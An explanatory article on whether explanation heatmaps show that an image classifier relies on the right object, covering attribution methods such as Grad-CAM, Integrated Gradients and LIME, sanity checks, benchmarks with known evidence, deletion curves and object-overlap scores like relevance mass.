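# Whether explanation heatmaps show that an image classifier understands objects, and how to measure it

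## What a heatmap shows and what it is taken to show

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "ship", "lighthouse" or "aeroplane". The label with the highest score is its answer. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers adjusted during training on labelled pictures. For a photograph of a cargo ship at sea, a good classifier might return a probability near 1 for "ship" and near 0 for every other label. The user cannot tell from these scores whether the classifier relied on the hull, the funnel or the waves.

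*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines a heatmap as a set of numbers, one for each pixel, that depend on the picture and the classifier. Software paints the numbers over the photograph as colours, often red for high values and blue for low ones. Researchers also call heatmaps "saliency maps" or "attribution maps", and they call the procedure that computes the numbers an attribution method. Each heatmap is for one picture and one label, so a harbour photograph has one heatmap for "ship" and another for "lighthouse". The parts useful for recognising a ship also vary from ship to ship. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the wheelhouse, the sails and the bow as examples, and notes that the average of many ship heatmaps points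 only to the centre of the image.

Here, the object is the thing that the label names. An object mask is the set of pixels that belong to the object. A person can draw the mask by hand, or software can render or estimate it. Everything outside the mask is context, such as the water, the sky, a quay or other boats when the object is a boat.

### How the numbers come about

Heatmaps from different methods look similar, but their values mean different things. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainable Deep Learning* that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know the method that produced it.

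The simplest numbers are gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the ship score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Samek and colleagues point out that this shows which changes would make the picture more or less ship-like, not which parts of the existing picture support the label "ship". A gradient can also be zero for an input that determines the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole score. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture, usually a black one, and blends it step by step into the real photograph. The method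 averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The results add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, so a black hull stays blank in the heatmap however much the classifier depends on it.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of neural network that keeps track of where in the picture a pattern occurs. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids with high values wherever some learned pattern is present. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before its conversion into a probability. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, the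 average gradient of the score over its cells, and adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so evidence against "ship" does not appear in the heatmap. The grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly discuss, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so colour around a small ship will spill onto the water regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

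Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a classifier was really locating the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the score at each position. For a patch $R$ the heatmap value is

$$h^c(R)=y^c(x)-y^c(x_{\setminus R})$$

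where $x$ is the photograph, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the same photograph with the patch covered, and $y^c$ is the class score. A large value means that the score fell when the patch disappeared. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the single square with many random masks. Each pixel's number is then the average score of the masked pictures in which that pixel stayed visible.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the picture into superpixels, patches of adjoining and similar pixels. LIME greys out random subsets of them, records the classifier's score for each altered picture, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more influence to versions close to the original. The model has one weight per superpixel, and these weights are the heatmap. The division into patches limits what the heatmap can express because, as *When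 Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains, it defines the regions that receive a weight. A superpixel that covers both hull and water gets a single weight for object and context together. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of present and absent patches can explain.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the score among regions using the Shapley value from game theory. A region's value is the change in score from adding it to the regions already present, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added. For example, suppose a picture has only two regions, ship and water, and the score is 0 with neither, 0.2 with the ship alone, 0.6 with the water alone and 1 with both. The ship adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so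 its value is 0.3. The same calculation gives the water 0.7. Occlusion, on the same classifier and picture, would give 0.4 for the ship and 0.8 for the water.

Neither pair of numbers is a mistake. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP in a family of 26 methods that all simulate removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which model output they measure and how they turn the changes into one number per part. The paper traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing cases that are alike except in one circumstance. Users may also have different questions in mind. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the field has no consensus on what these maps are for, and the pixels that answer "Why a husky?" can differ from those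 that answer "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"

### Four claims about the ship

People use heatmaps partly because a classifier can be accurate for a poor reason. Ships are usually on water, so in most collections of photographs water predicts the label "ship" rather well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses the term "shortcut" when a model bases its decisions on that feature. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as with ships and water. Others come from how the data were collected, for instance if only the ship pictures carry a photographer's signature. Relevance depends on the task, so a program that sorts photographs into seascapes and landscapes should rely on the water rather than the ship.

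Ordinary testing does not expose such a rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain that an intended rule and a shortcut can both do well when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. They perform differently on shifted test data, where the old correlation no longer holds, as with a ship in dry dock. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a real classifier that used water to recognise boats and rails to recognise trains, and notes that such a rule will fail when a sailing boat lies on a trailer.

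Now suppose that the classifier labels the cargo ship correctly and the heatmap is red all over the hull. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier knows what a ship is. Even a more modest inference is open to question: *Feature salience* (2026) reports that many developers and users of attribution methods believe that strongly highlighted features are informative about the class, and disputes it. The conclusion about the ship runs together four claims:

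1. The highlighted pixels lie on the ship.
2. The ship score depends on those pixels.
3. The score depends on the features that make the thing a ship.
4. The classifier has a concept of a ship.

Counting the highlighted pixels that fall inside an object mask shows whether a heatmap lies on the ship. But the count can be high even when the classifier's score does not depend on the ship at all. For example, on a calm sea the ship has nearly all the sharp edges, so an attribution method that responds mainly to edges would highlight the ship for any classifier, including one that uses only the water. Researchers have other tests for this kind of failure. Samek and colleagues add an example from handwriting. A heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 does not show why the figure is a 3 and not an 8, because part of the evidence is the missing stroke on the left, in pixels that a mask of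 the digit would leave out.

To test whether a classifier's score depends on the ship's pixels, someone has to alter the ship and leave the water alone, then do the reverse, and compare the changes in score. This measures object reliance, the degree to which the output depends on the object's pixels rather than on the context. High object reliance doesn't establish which feature of the ship matters, because a shortcut can lie on the object itself. If most ships in the training pictures belonged to one company, the classifier might rely on the emblem on the funnel. Covering the ship would then lower the score, just as it would for a classifier that used the shape of the hull. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, show a similar pattern in a heatmap for an object detector, a program that also draws a box around each thing it finds. The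 highlight for "laptop" is on the Apple logo.

To test whether a classifier relies on the features that define a ship, one therefore has to separate the ship's own features from one another. One would paint out the emblem and keep the hull, or change the hull and keep the emblem, and try the classifier on ships that never had the emblem. But people first have to decide which features define a ship. No heatmap can settle that, because it depends on what the word "ship" means, and the answer is rarely a single feature. Geirhos and colleagues remark that texture, for example, is only one of many attributes that define an object.

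A classifier could pass all of this and still treat the bow, the deck and the funnel as loose cues. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this kind of training selects any feature that is enough to tell the labels apart on the given data, regardless of how that feature combines with the others that define the object. If ships are the only labeled objects with a pointed bow, a pointed bow may be enough. A picture with pieces of ship scattered across the frame might then score as high as a ship, and an aerial view that hides the shape of the bow might score low. To argue that the classifier has a concept of a ship, one would need to know how it handles unfamiliar kinds of ship, viewpoints, settings and arrangements of parts, and probably something about what the network represents internally. What else a concept requires is a separate question.

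### Plausibility and faithfulness

A heatmap can be good in two quite different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about programs that process language, but their terms carry over to images. By plausibility they mean how convincing an interpretation is to people, and by faithfulness how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the interpretation is faithful. For a heatmap, plausibility is agreement with what a person expects to see highlighted. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is agreement with what the output in fact depends on. In the simplest version of the ship case there are four combinations:

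| | Heatmap on the ship | Heatmap on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the ship | plausible and faithful | neither |
| Classifier uses the water | plausible but not faithful | faithful but not plausible |

A person who reads the label "ship" expects the colour to be on the ship, because that is what a person would use to identify it. If the classifier relies on the water, an accurate heatmap has to colour the water, and it should look wrong to that person. A method that coloured the hull instead would look better but hide the fault the user needed to find. Petsiuk and colleagues make this argument with a car on a road. If the road led the classifier to "car", comparing the heatmap with a box around the car gives an accurate heatmap a worse score.

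A heatmap that highlights an object's surroundings does not always mean the classifier is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a butterfly in which their method also highlights the leaf, and they accept that surroundings may contribute to a prediction. People also recognise objects faster where they expect to find them, as Geirhos and colleagues note, though they cope much better than networks when the context is missing.

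The viewer can tell from the heatmap which column of the table applies, but not which row. Red water may mean that the classifier uses a shortcut or that the attribution method does not work, and a red hull is just as ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the interpretation. They treat a heatmap as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and they prefer degrees of faithfulness to a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies to test faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

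## Checking that the heatmap tracks the model

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where the brightness changes sharply, without using a classifier. If an attribution method works like an edge detector, much of its heatmap for the ship on a calm sea will lie inside the object mask, giving a high object score even for an untrained network. The score would then reflect the photograph rather than the classifier. Before measuring how much of a heatmap lies on the object, one should therefore check that the heatmap changes when the classifier does.

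### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, with random ones. It starts with the layer nearest the output and randomises one more layer at each step until nothing learned is left. This took 17 steps with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. After each step, they computed a new heatmap and compared it with the trained network's. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If a heatmap hardly changes as the weights are randomised, it cannot show what the classifier had learned.

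In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. This network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess on new ones, so its heatmaps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, where an explanation that stays the same does not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis.

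Plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed a good deal in both tests, but Guided Backpropagation heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards the negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp pictures that many people find attractive. After the model was trained on shuffled labels, the method still gave positive values to most of a handwritten 0. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation heatmap by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, had doubts about that result because the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted version looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation ones, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero and the product should have been zero too.

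Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but dropped to zero almost at once when they kept them. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph itself shows through. Someone who discards the signs before drawing the heatmap would therefore see a bird whether or not the network had been randomised.

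Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why an untrained network can produce outlines. They analysed a single-layer network that slides one small filter over the picture and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring filter positions gave a positive result. In a flat region such as open sky, these positions all give the same result, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of positive results changes, so the gradient changes too.

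The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the heatmaps change when the weights do, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a method that produced fresh random noise for every network would also pass. The test gives a reason to reject, for this purpose, any method that fails it, but passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the network in some way.

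### Does the outcome depend on the pictures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a heatmap method can fail this check without being faulty. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights it. A heatmap for an untrained network may well highlight it too, because random filters also respond to the strokes, and the two heatmaps then look alike. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since many show one centred object.

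In statistical terms the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network has learned and which pictures the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks that could have produced the same picture:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the heatmap for picture $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. The 2018 test is the special case in which the sum includes only the usual task.

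They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the added shape. A third task put two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the two photographs when the network was untrained or had been trained on ordinary photographs. When the network had been trained on the pairs, both methods highlighted only the espresso, so Guided Backpropagation passed this test.

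Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and presented the results mainly as example heatmaps. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, but argue that the randomisation test, when done with suitable pictures, may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad ones.

The original failure still matters for object scores, because most people who compute them use photographs with one prominent object, and Guided Backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for trained and untrained networks on such photographs. A simple precaution is to compute the object score twice, once for the trained network and once after randomising its weights. If 80% of the heatmap lies on the ship before randomisation and 75% after, the score is very weak evidence of what the network learned.

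### Pictures with known evidence

To test whether a heatmap is right, which randomisation cannot do, researchers build pictures in which they know beforehand where the evidence is. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used rendered scenes with 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The evidence should be on the cyan sphere, and the rendering software supplies that sphere's exact mask. A different question about the same scene moves the evidence to a different object, so a method that outlines everything will do badly. The dataset has 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complicated. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions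 correctly.

Arras and colleagues measured relevance mass, the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the mask. The best method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. On single-object questions, LRP averaged 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71, Guided Backpropagation 0.58, plain gradients 0.49 and Grad-CAM 0.09. Arras and colleagues point out that this contradicts the randomisation results, in which gradients and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed.

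The two tests measure different things, which explains some of the conflict. Guided Backpropagation put 0.72 of its total relevance on objects of any kind and 0.58 on the object in the question, so it did more than trace outlines. Grad-CAM scored low at least partly because its grid is coarse and many of the objects were small. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, in 128-by-128 pictures, its relevance mass rose to 0.29. Its score on a second measure, the share of the highest-valued pixels that fall inside the mask, rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Arras and colleagues themselves attribute Grad-CAM's low scores to its averaging of gradients.

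There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same test that produced the ranking, and the settings mattered a lot. Integrated Gradients, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with the usual black baseline. Samek, one of the co-authors, also helped invent LRP. The test also assumes that the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this by looking separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself, and the scores were similar.

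Users of heatmaps often worry about the opposite case, in which the network relies on something other than the expected object. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a classifier that labels a picture "baseball bat" because it contains a hitter and a glove. They built simpler images from a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all white on black, and chose the labels so that each network would learn a particular rule. In one of seven settings, the label depends only on the large box. In another, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. In four more, the presence of one object determines which of the others matters. The networks were right at least 90% of the time on every combination of objects, which is good evidence that they had learned the intended rules.

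Kim and colleagues counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of its total lay on the objects that the rule used. When the rule involved one object, most methods met this threshold on average, but gradients and Guided Backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the picture with its activity on a baseline, succeeded for every combination of objects under both single-object rules. When the rule involved several objects, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached one half on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Adding an irrelevant object also drew part of the heatmap towards it. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the worst results even worse.

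Integrated Gradients coloured essentially every object in the example pictures, including the large box in networks that did not use it. A heatmap can therefore cover the ship partly because the ship is there, which is a serious problem for anyone using heatmaps to infer whether a network relies on an object. In a poster about the work, Kim and colleagues list this as a difficulty for users. They based this on their own comparison of example heatmaps and did not run an experiment with users.

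### Removing parts

The tests so far treat an object as either relevant or irrelevant. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured how much each part of an object matters. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To measure how much the beak matters, they rendered the same bird without a beak and recorded how far the network's score for its species fell. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on pictures like this. Erasing a beak from an ordinary photograph would leave a patch unlike anything in the training data.

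The correctness score compares these drops with the heatmap's values:

$$SD=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

For each of the $N$ test pictures, $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the heatmap's total on each part and the drop in the network's score when that part is missing. A heatmap with no relation to the true order would get about 0.5. Other scores measure whether the highlighted parts are enough to produce the network's answer, and whether the highlighted area moves when the heatmap is made for a different species.

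Hesse and colleagues tried 24 combinations of network and explanation method. All of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably rank them by importance. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods they tested on several kinds of network. Grad-CAM and RISE often missed relevant parts, perhaps because the parts were small. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, so a method's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

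Removing one part at a time treats the parts as if the network handled each separately, a limitation that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one may hardly change the score, and both will appear unimportant.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, repeated the exercise with white silhouettes of the birds on black. Some species were indistinguishable without colour, which left 47. They compared heatmaps from six attribution methods with the measured importance of the parts. Their similarity measure adds up the smaller of the heatmap's value and the true value at each pixel, and equals 1 for a perfect match. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.380, gradients 0.378, RISE 0.343, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP)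 0.342 and LIME 0.293. A second measure tests whether important pixels get higher values than randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 as the level of chance. LIME scored highest on this measure at 0.932, followed by KernelSHAP at 0.848, while gradients (0.500) and Integrated Gradients (0.510) were at or near chance.

The method that scored best on one measure therefore scored worst on the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into superpixels, which separates the bird neatly from the background. That helps with the second measure but does not distinguish the wing from the tail. The similarity scores also varied widely between pictures. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.43, larger than the average.

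### Deletion and insertion curves

Ordinary photographs have no known correct heatmap to compare with, so testers usually use a deletion curve instead. They cover the pixels in stages, starting with those that have the highest heatmap values, and record the classifier's score after each stage. If the highest values mark the pixels that matter to the classifier, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a quick rise and a large area. The paper that introduced RISE used both.

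The main difficulty is that a half-covered photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the ship is gone or because the network reacts oddly to a jagged grey patch. One remedy is to train a new network on pictures with the pixels already removed, but Arras and colleagues object that this tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. A study that retrained networks this way found Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation no better than random guesses about which pixels matter, whereas both methods did well on CLEVR-XAI.

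Another remedy is ROAD (Remove And Debias), which blends the removed pixels into their surroundings. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use a version that removes pixels in both orders:

$$\mathrm{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big(f(x_{\mathrm{least},k})-f(x_{\mathrm{most},k})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label. One picture has lost the fraction $k of its pixels ranked least important, and the other has lost the same fraction ranked most important. The fractions in $K$ are 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The score depends only on the order of the pixels. Suppose one heatmap gives the ship 1.0 and the water 0.9, and another gives them 1.0 and 0.1. ROAD scores both the same, although the share of the heatmap on the ship is very different. A good deletion curve therefore does not validate the heatmap values used to compute relevance mass.

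Some popular measures are much worse. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the heatmap, so that only highlighted areas stay bright, and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a heatmap with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. It scored about as well as real heatmaps on Average Drop and on a composite measure meant to catch such tricks, but poorly on ROAD.

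To test which measures are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help the networks, which were right about 99% of the time. The researchers treated the shape itself as the correct heatmap, though a network might need only a corner of it. Across ten attribution methods and four networks, they checked how closely each measure's scores tracked the heatmaps' similarity to the shape. Average Drop tracked it least closely. ARCC, their own combination of ROAD with two other measures, tracked it best, but on FunnyBirds ROAD alone did about equally well.

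These comparisons average over many pictures, and scores for a single heatmap are less dependable. Tomsett and co-authors (2020) applied reliability statistics from psychological testing to the scores of individual heatmaps and found that the scores can be unreliable and inconsistent. They also found that small choices in the calculation, which vary between papers, change the results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that several later studies reached similar conclusions. A deletion curve for one ship photograph is therefore a poor reason to trust that photograph's heatmap.

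### Choosing a method

Practitioners have to choose a method even though none is clearly best. The table gives the results for five methods that appear in more than one test.

| Method | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Relevance mass on the right object (Arras and colleagues) | More than half on the objects used, on average (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | passed | 0.49 | no, even for one object |
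| Grad-CAM | passed | 0.09 | yes for one object, no for several |
| Guided Backpropagation | failed | 0.58 | no, even for one object |
| Integrated Gradients | signs changed, outline stayed | 0.71 | yes for one object, borderline for several |
| LRP | no result | 0.85 | yes for one object, borderline for several |

Integrated Gradients and LRP have the best record in tests where the evidence is known, but both need careful settings. Grad-CAM is reasonable for large objects but poor for small ones. Guided Backpropagation is hard to recommend for object scores because of its results on untrained networks. Results vary with the network and the pictures, so it makes sense to repeat the randomisation test on one's own classifier and to score an edge detector's output the same way for comparison.

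It also helps to use two methods that work differently, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Two gradient methods are likely to share their mistakes. On the bird silhouettes, for example, gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had almost the same similarity scores. Occlusion has other weaknesses, such as those caused by the grey patch and its size, so its agreement with Integrated Gradients is better evidence than agreement between two gradient methods. It is still not proof, because both could respond to the same emblem on the funnel. If Integrated Gradients highlights the hull and occlusion highlights the water, the object score depends on the method, and publishing only one of the heatmaps hides this from the reader.

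## Scoring how much of the heatmap lies on the object

Once a heatmap has passed such checks, one can measure how much of it lies on the object. Studies give these scores many names, but most of the scores use one of five calculations. All five compare a heatmap with an object mask, but they don't test whether the classifier depends on the highlighted pixels.

A tiny example makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a picture has only 16 cells, and the ship fills the middle four, printed in bold:

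$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&\mathbf{4}&\mathbf{4}&5\\1&\mathbf{3}&\mathbf{1}&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The ship's cells add up to 12 and the context cells add up to 8. The highest value, 5, is just to the right of the ship, where there might be a buoy.

### Five calculations

In the formulas below, $A_i$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $i$, $M$ is the object mask, $n$ is the number of pixels in the mask and $N$ is the number in the whole picture. $T_n$ is the set of the $n$ pixels with the highest values. $S$ is the set of pixels with values above a threshold, here half the heatmap's maximum.

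| Score | Formula | Question | Result on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 if the highest-valued pixel is in $M$, otherwise 0 | Is the peak on the object? | 0, a miss |
| Relevance mass | $\sum_{i\in M}A_i\,/\,\sum_i A_i$ | What share of the heatmap's total is on the object? | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | $\lvert T_n\cap M\rvert\,/\,n$ | If we keep as many top pixels as the object has, what share of them is on it? | 3/4 = 0.75 |
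| Intersection over union (IoU) | $\lvert S\cap M\rvert\,/\,\lvert S\cup M\rvert$ | How closely does the highlighted area match the object's area? | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Outside-inside ratio | $\frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{i\notin M}A_i\,\Big/\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in M}A_i$ | How high is the average context pixel compared with the average object pixel? | 0.67/3 = 0.22 |

A low outside-inside ratio is good, and a ratio of 1 means the object and context have the same average. For the other four scores, higher is better.

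The pointing game scores only one pixel of a heatmap. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows two heatmaps that both count as hits, although the one for "zebra" has 61.6% of its total on or right beside the zebra and the one for "person" has 14.7% on or right beside the person. It also shows heatmaps for a horse and a boat that miss by a few pixels, although more than half of each total is on the object. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024), LIME heatmaps for photographs of a workspace that a person shares with a robot arm scored 100% on the pointing game, but on average only 18.6% of their total fell inside the box around the object.

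Relevance mass uses the value of every pixel, so a few extreme values can change it a lot. If the 5 on the grid were a 20, the mass would drop from 0.60 to 0.34. Rank accuracy would stay at 0.75, because it uses only how the pixels rank. Arras and colleagues point out this difference, and on their rendered scenes the mass scores varied more from picture to picture than the rank scores.

Rank accuracy works poorly when a classifier uses only a small part of a large object. Suppose a heatmap has all its value in one of the ship's four cells. Its relevance mass is a perfect 1, but to compute rank accuracy, three more cells must be chosen from fifteen tied at zero. Its IoU is only 0.25, because three quarters of the ship is not highlighted. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because a classifier may need only part of an object, and a heatmap that correctly shows this should not lose points. Relevance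 mass has the opposite weakness, since a heatmap that covers only the emblem on the funnel still gets a perfect score.

The outside-inside ratio depends on how much empty space surrounds the object. If the picture had twelve more cells of sky, all with the value 0, the ratio would fall from 0.22 to 0.11, even though the buoy would be just as prominent as before. The relevance mass would still be 0.60.

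### One score under several names

Relevance mass has more names than any of the other scores. The energy-based pointing game, which Andres and colleagues use, is the same fraction with a bounding box in place of the mask. The Weighting Game is relevance mass on a slightly enlarged mask. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) defines a Background Energy Ratio, which is one minus the relevance mass. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extends the Focus score, which needs no masks. The tester joins four photographs, two of them from the target class, into a mosaic and calculates the share of the positive attribution that falls on those two. An uninformative heatmap would therefore score 0.5.

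ObAlEx, Importance Mass and the pixel ratio also compare the heatmap on the object with the whole heatmap. You can't tell from a score's name how a study treated negative values or rescaled the heatmap before dividing, and both steps can change the result a good deal.

### Mask or box

Boxes are much quicker to draw than masks, but they include some context. On the grid, a looser box of two rows and three columns contains the ship, the 5 and a zero. With the same classifier and heatmap, the relevance mass rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and the pointing game changes from a miss to a hit.

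The background inside a bounding box matters most when the classifier uses something close to the object. A box around a sailing boat contains a lot of sky on both sides of the mast. If the classifier relies on that sky, a score based on the box will count it as part of the boat, and the user will miss the shortcut.

An exact mask can be too strict, though. Raatikainen and Rahtu enlarge theirs with a 9 by 9 pixel square, which adds four pixels on every side, because an object's outer edges may also help to identify it. This affects small objects more. In their 224 by 224 pixel pictures, the area of a 100 by 100 pixel object grows by 17%, while that of a 20 by 20 pixel object almost doubles. A study that enlarges its masks should ideally also report the score for the original masks.

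Masks also contain mistakes. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examine heatmaps for aerial and satellite images, where pixel-by-pixel maps of the ground are expensive to make and go out of date. They add that these scores don't account for things that usually occur together, such as ships and sea.

### Negative values

Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP can all give a pixel a negative value, meaning that it counts against the label, whereas Grad-CAM keeps only positive values. To see why this matters, suppose that two of the zeros in the grid's context were −2 instead. Relevance mass then has at least four possible values:

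| Treatment of negative values | Total on the ship | Total of the heatmap | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace them with zero | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Ignore the minus signs | 12 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Add them as they are | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Rescale all values to run from 0 to 1 | 2.86 | 6.86 | 0.42 |

Adding the values with their signs is the riskiest choice, because positive and negative values in the context cancel out. A classifier that is strongly influenced by the water can then appear unaffected by it. If the context's total falls below zero, the object's share exceeds 1.

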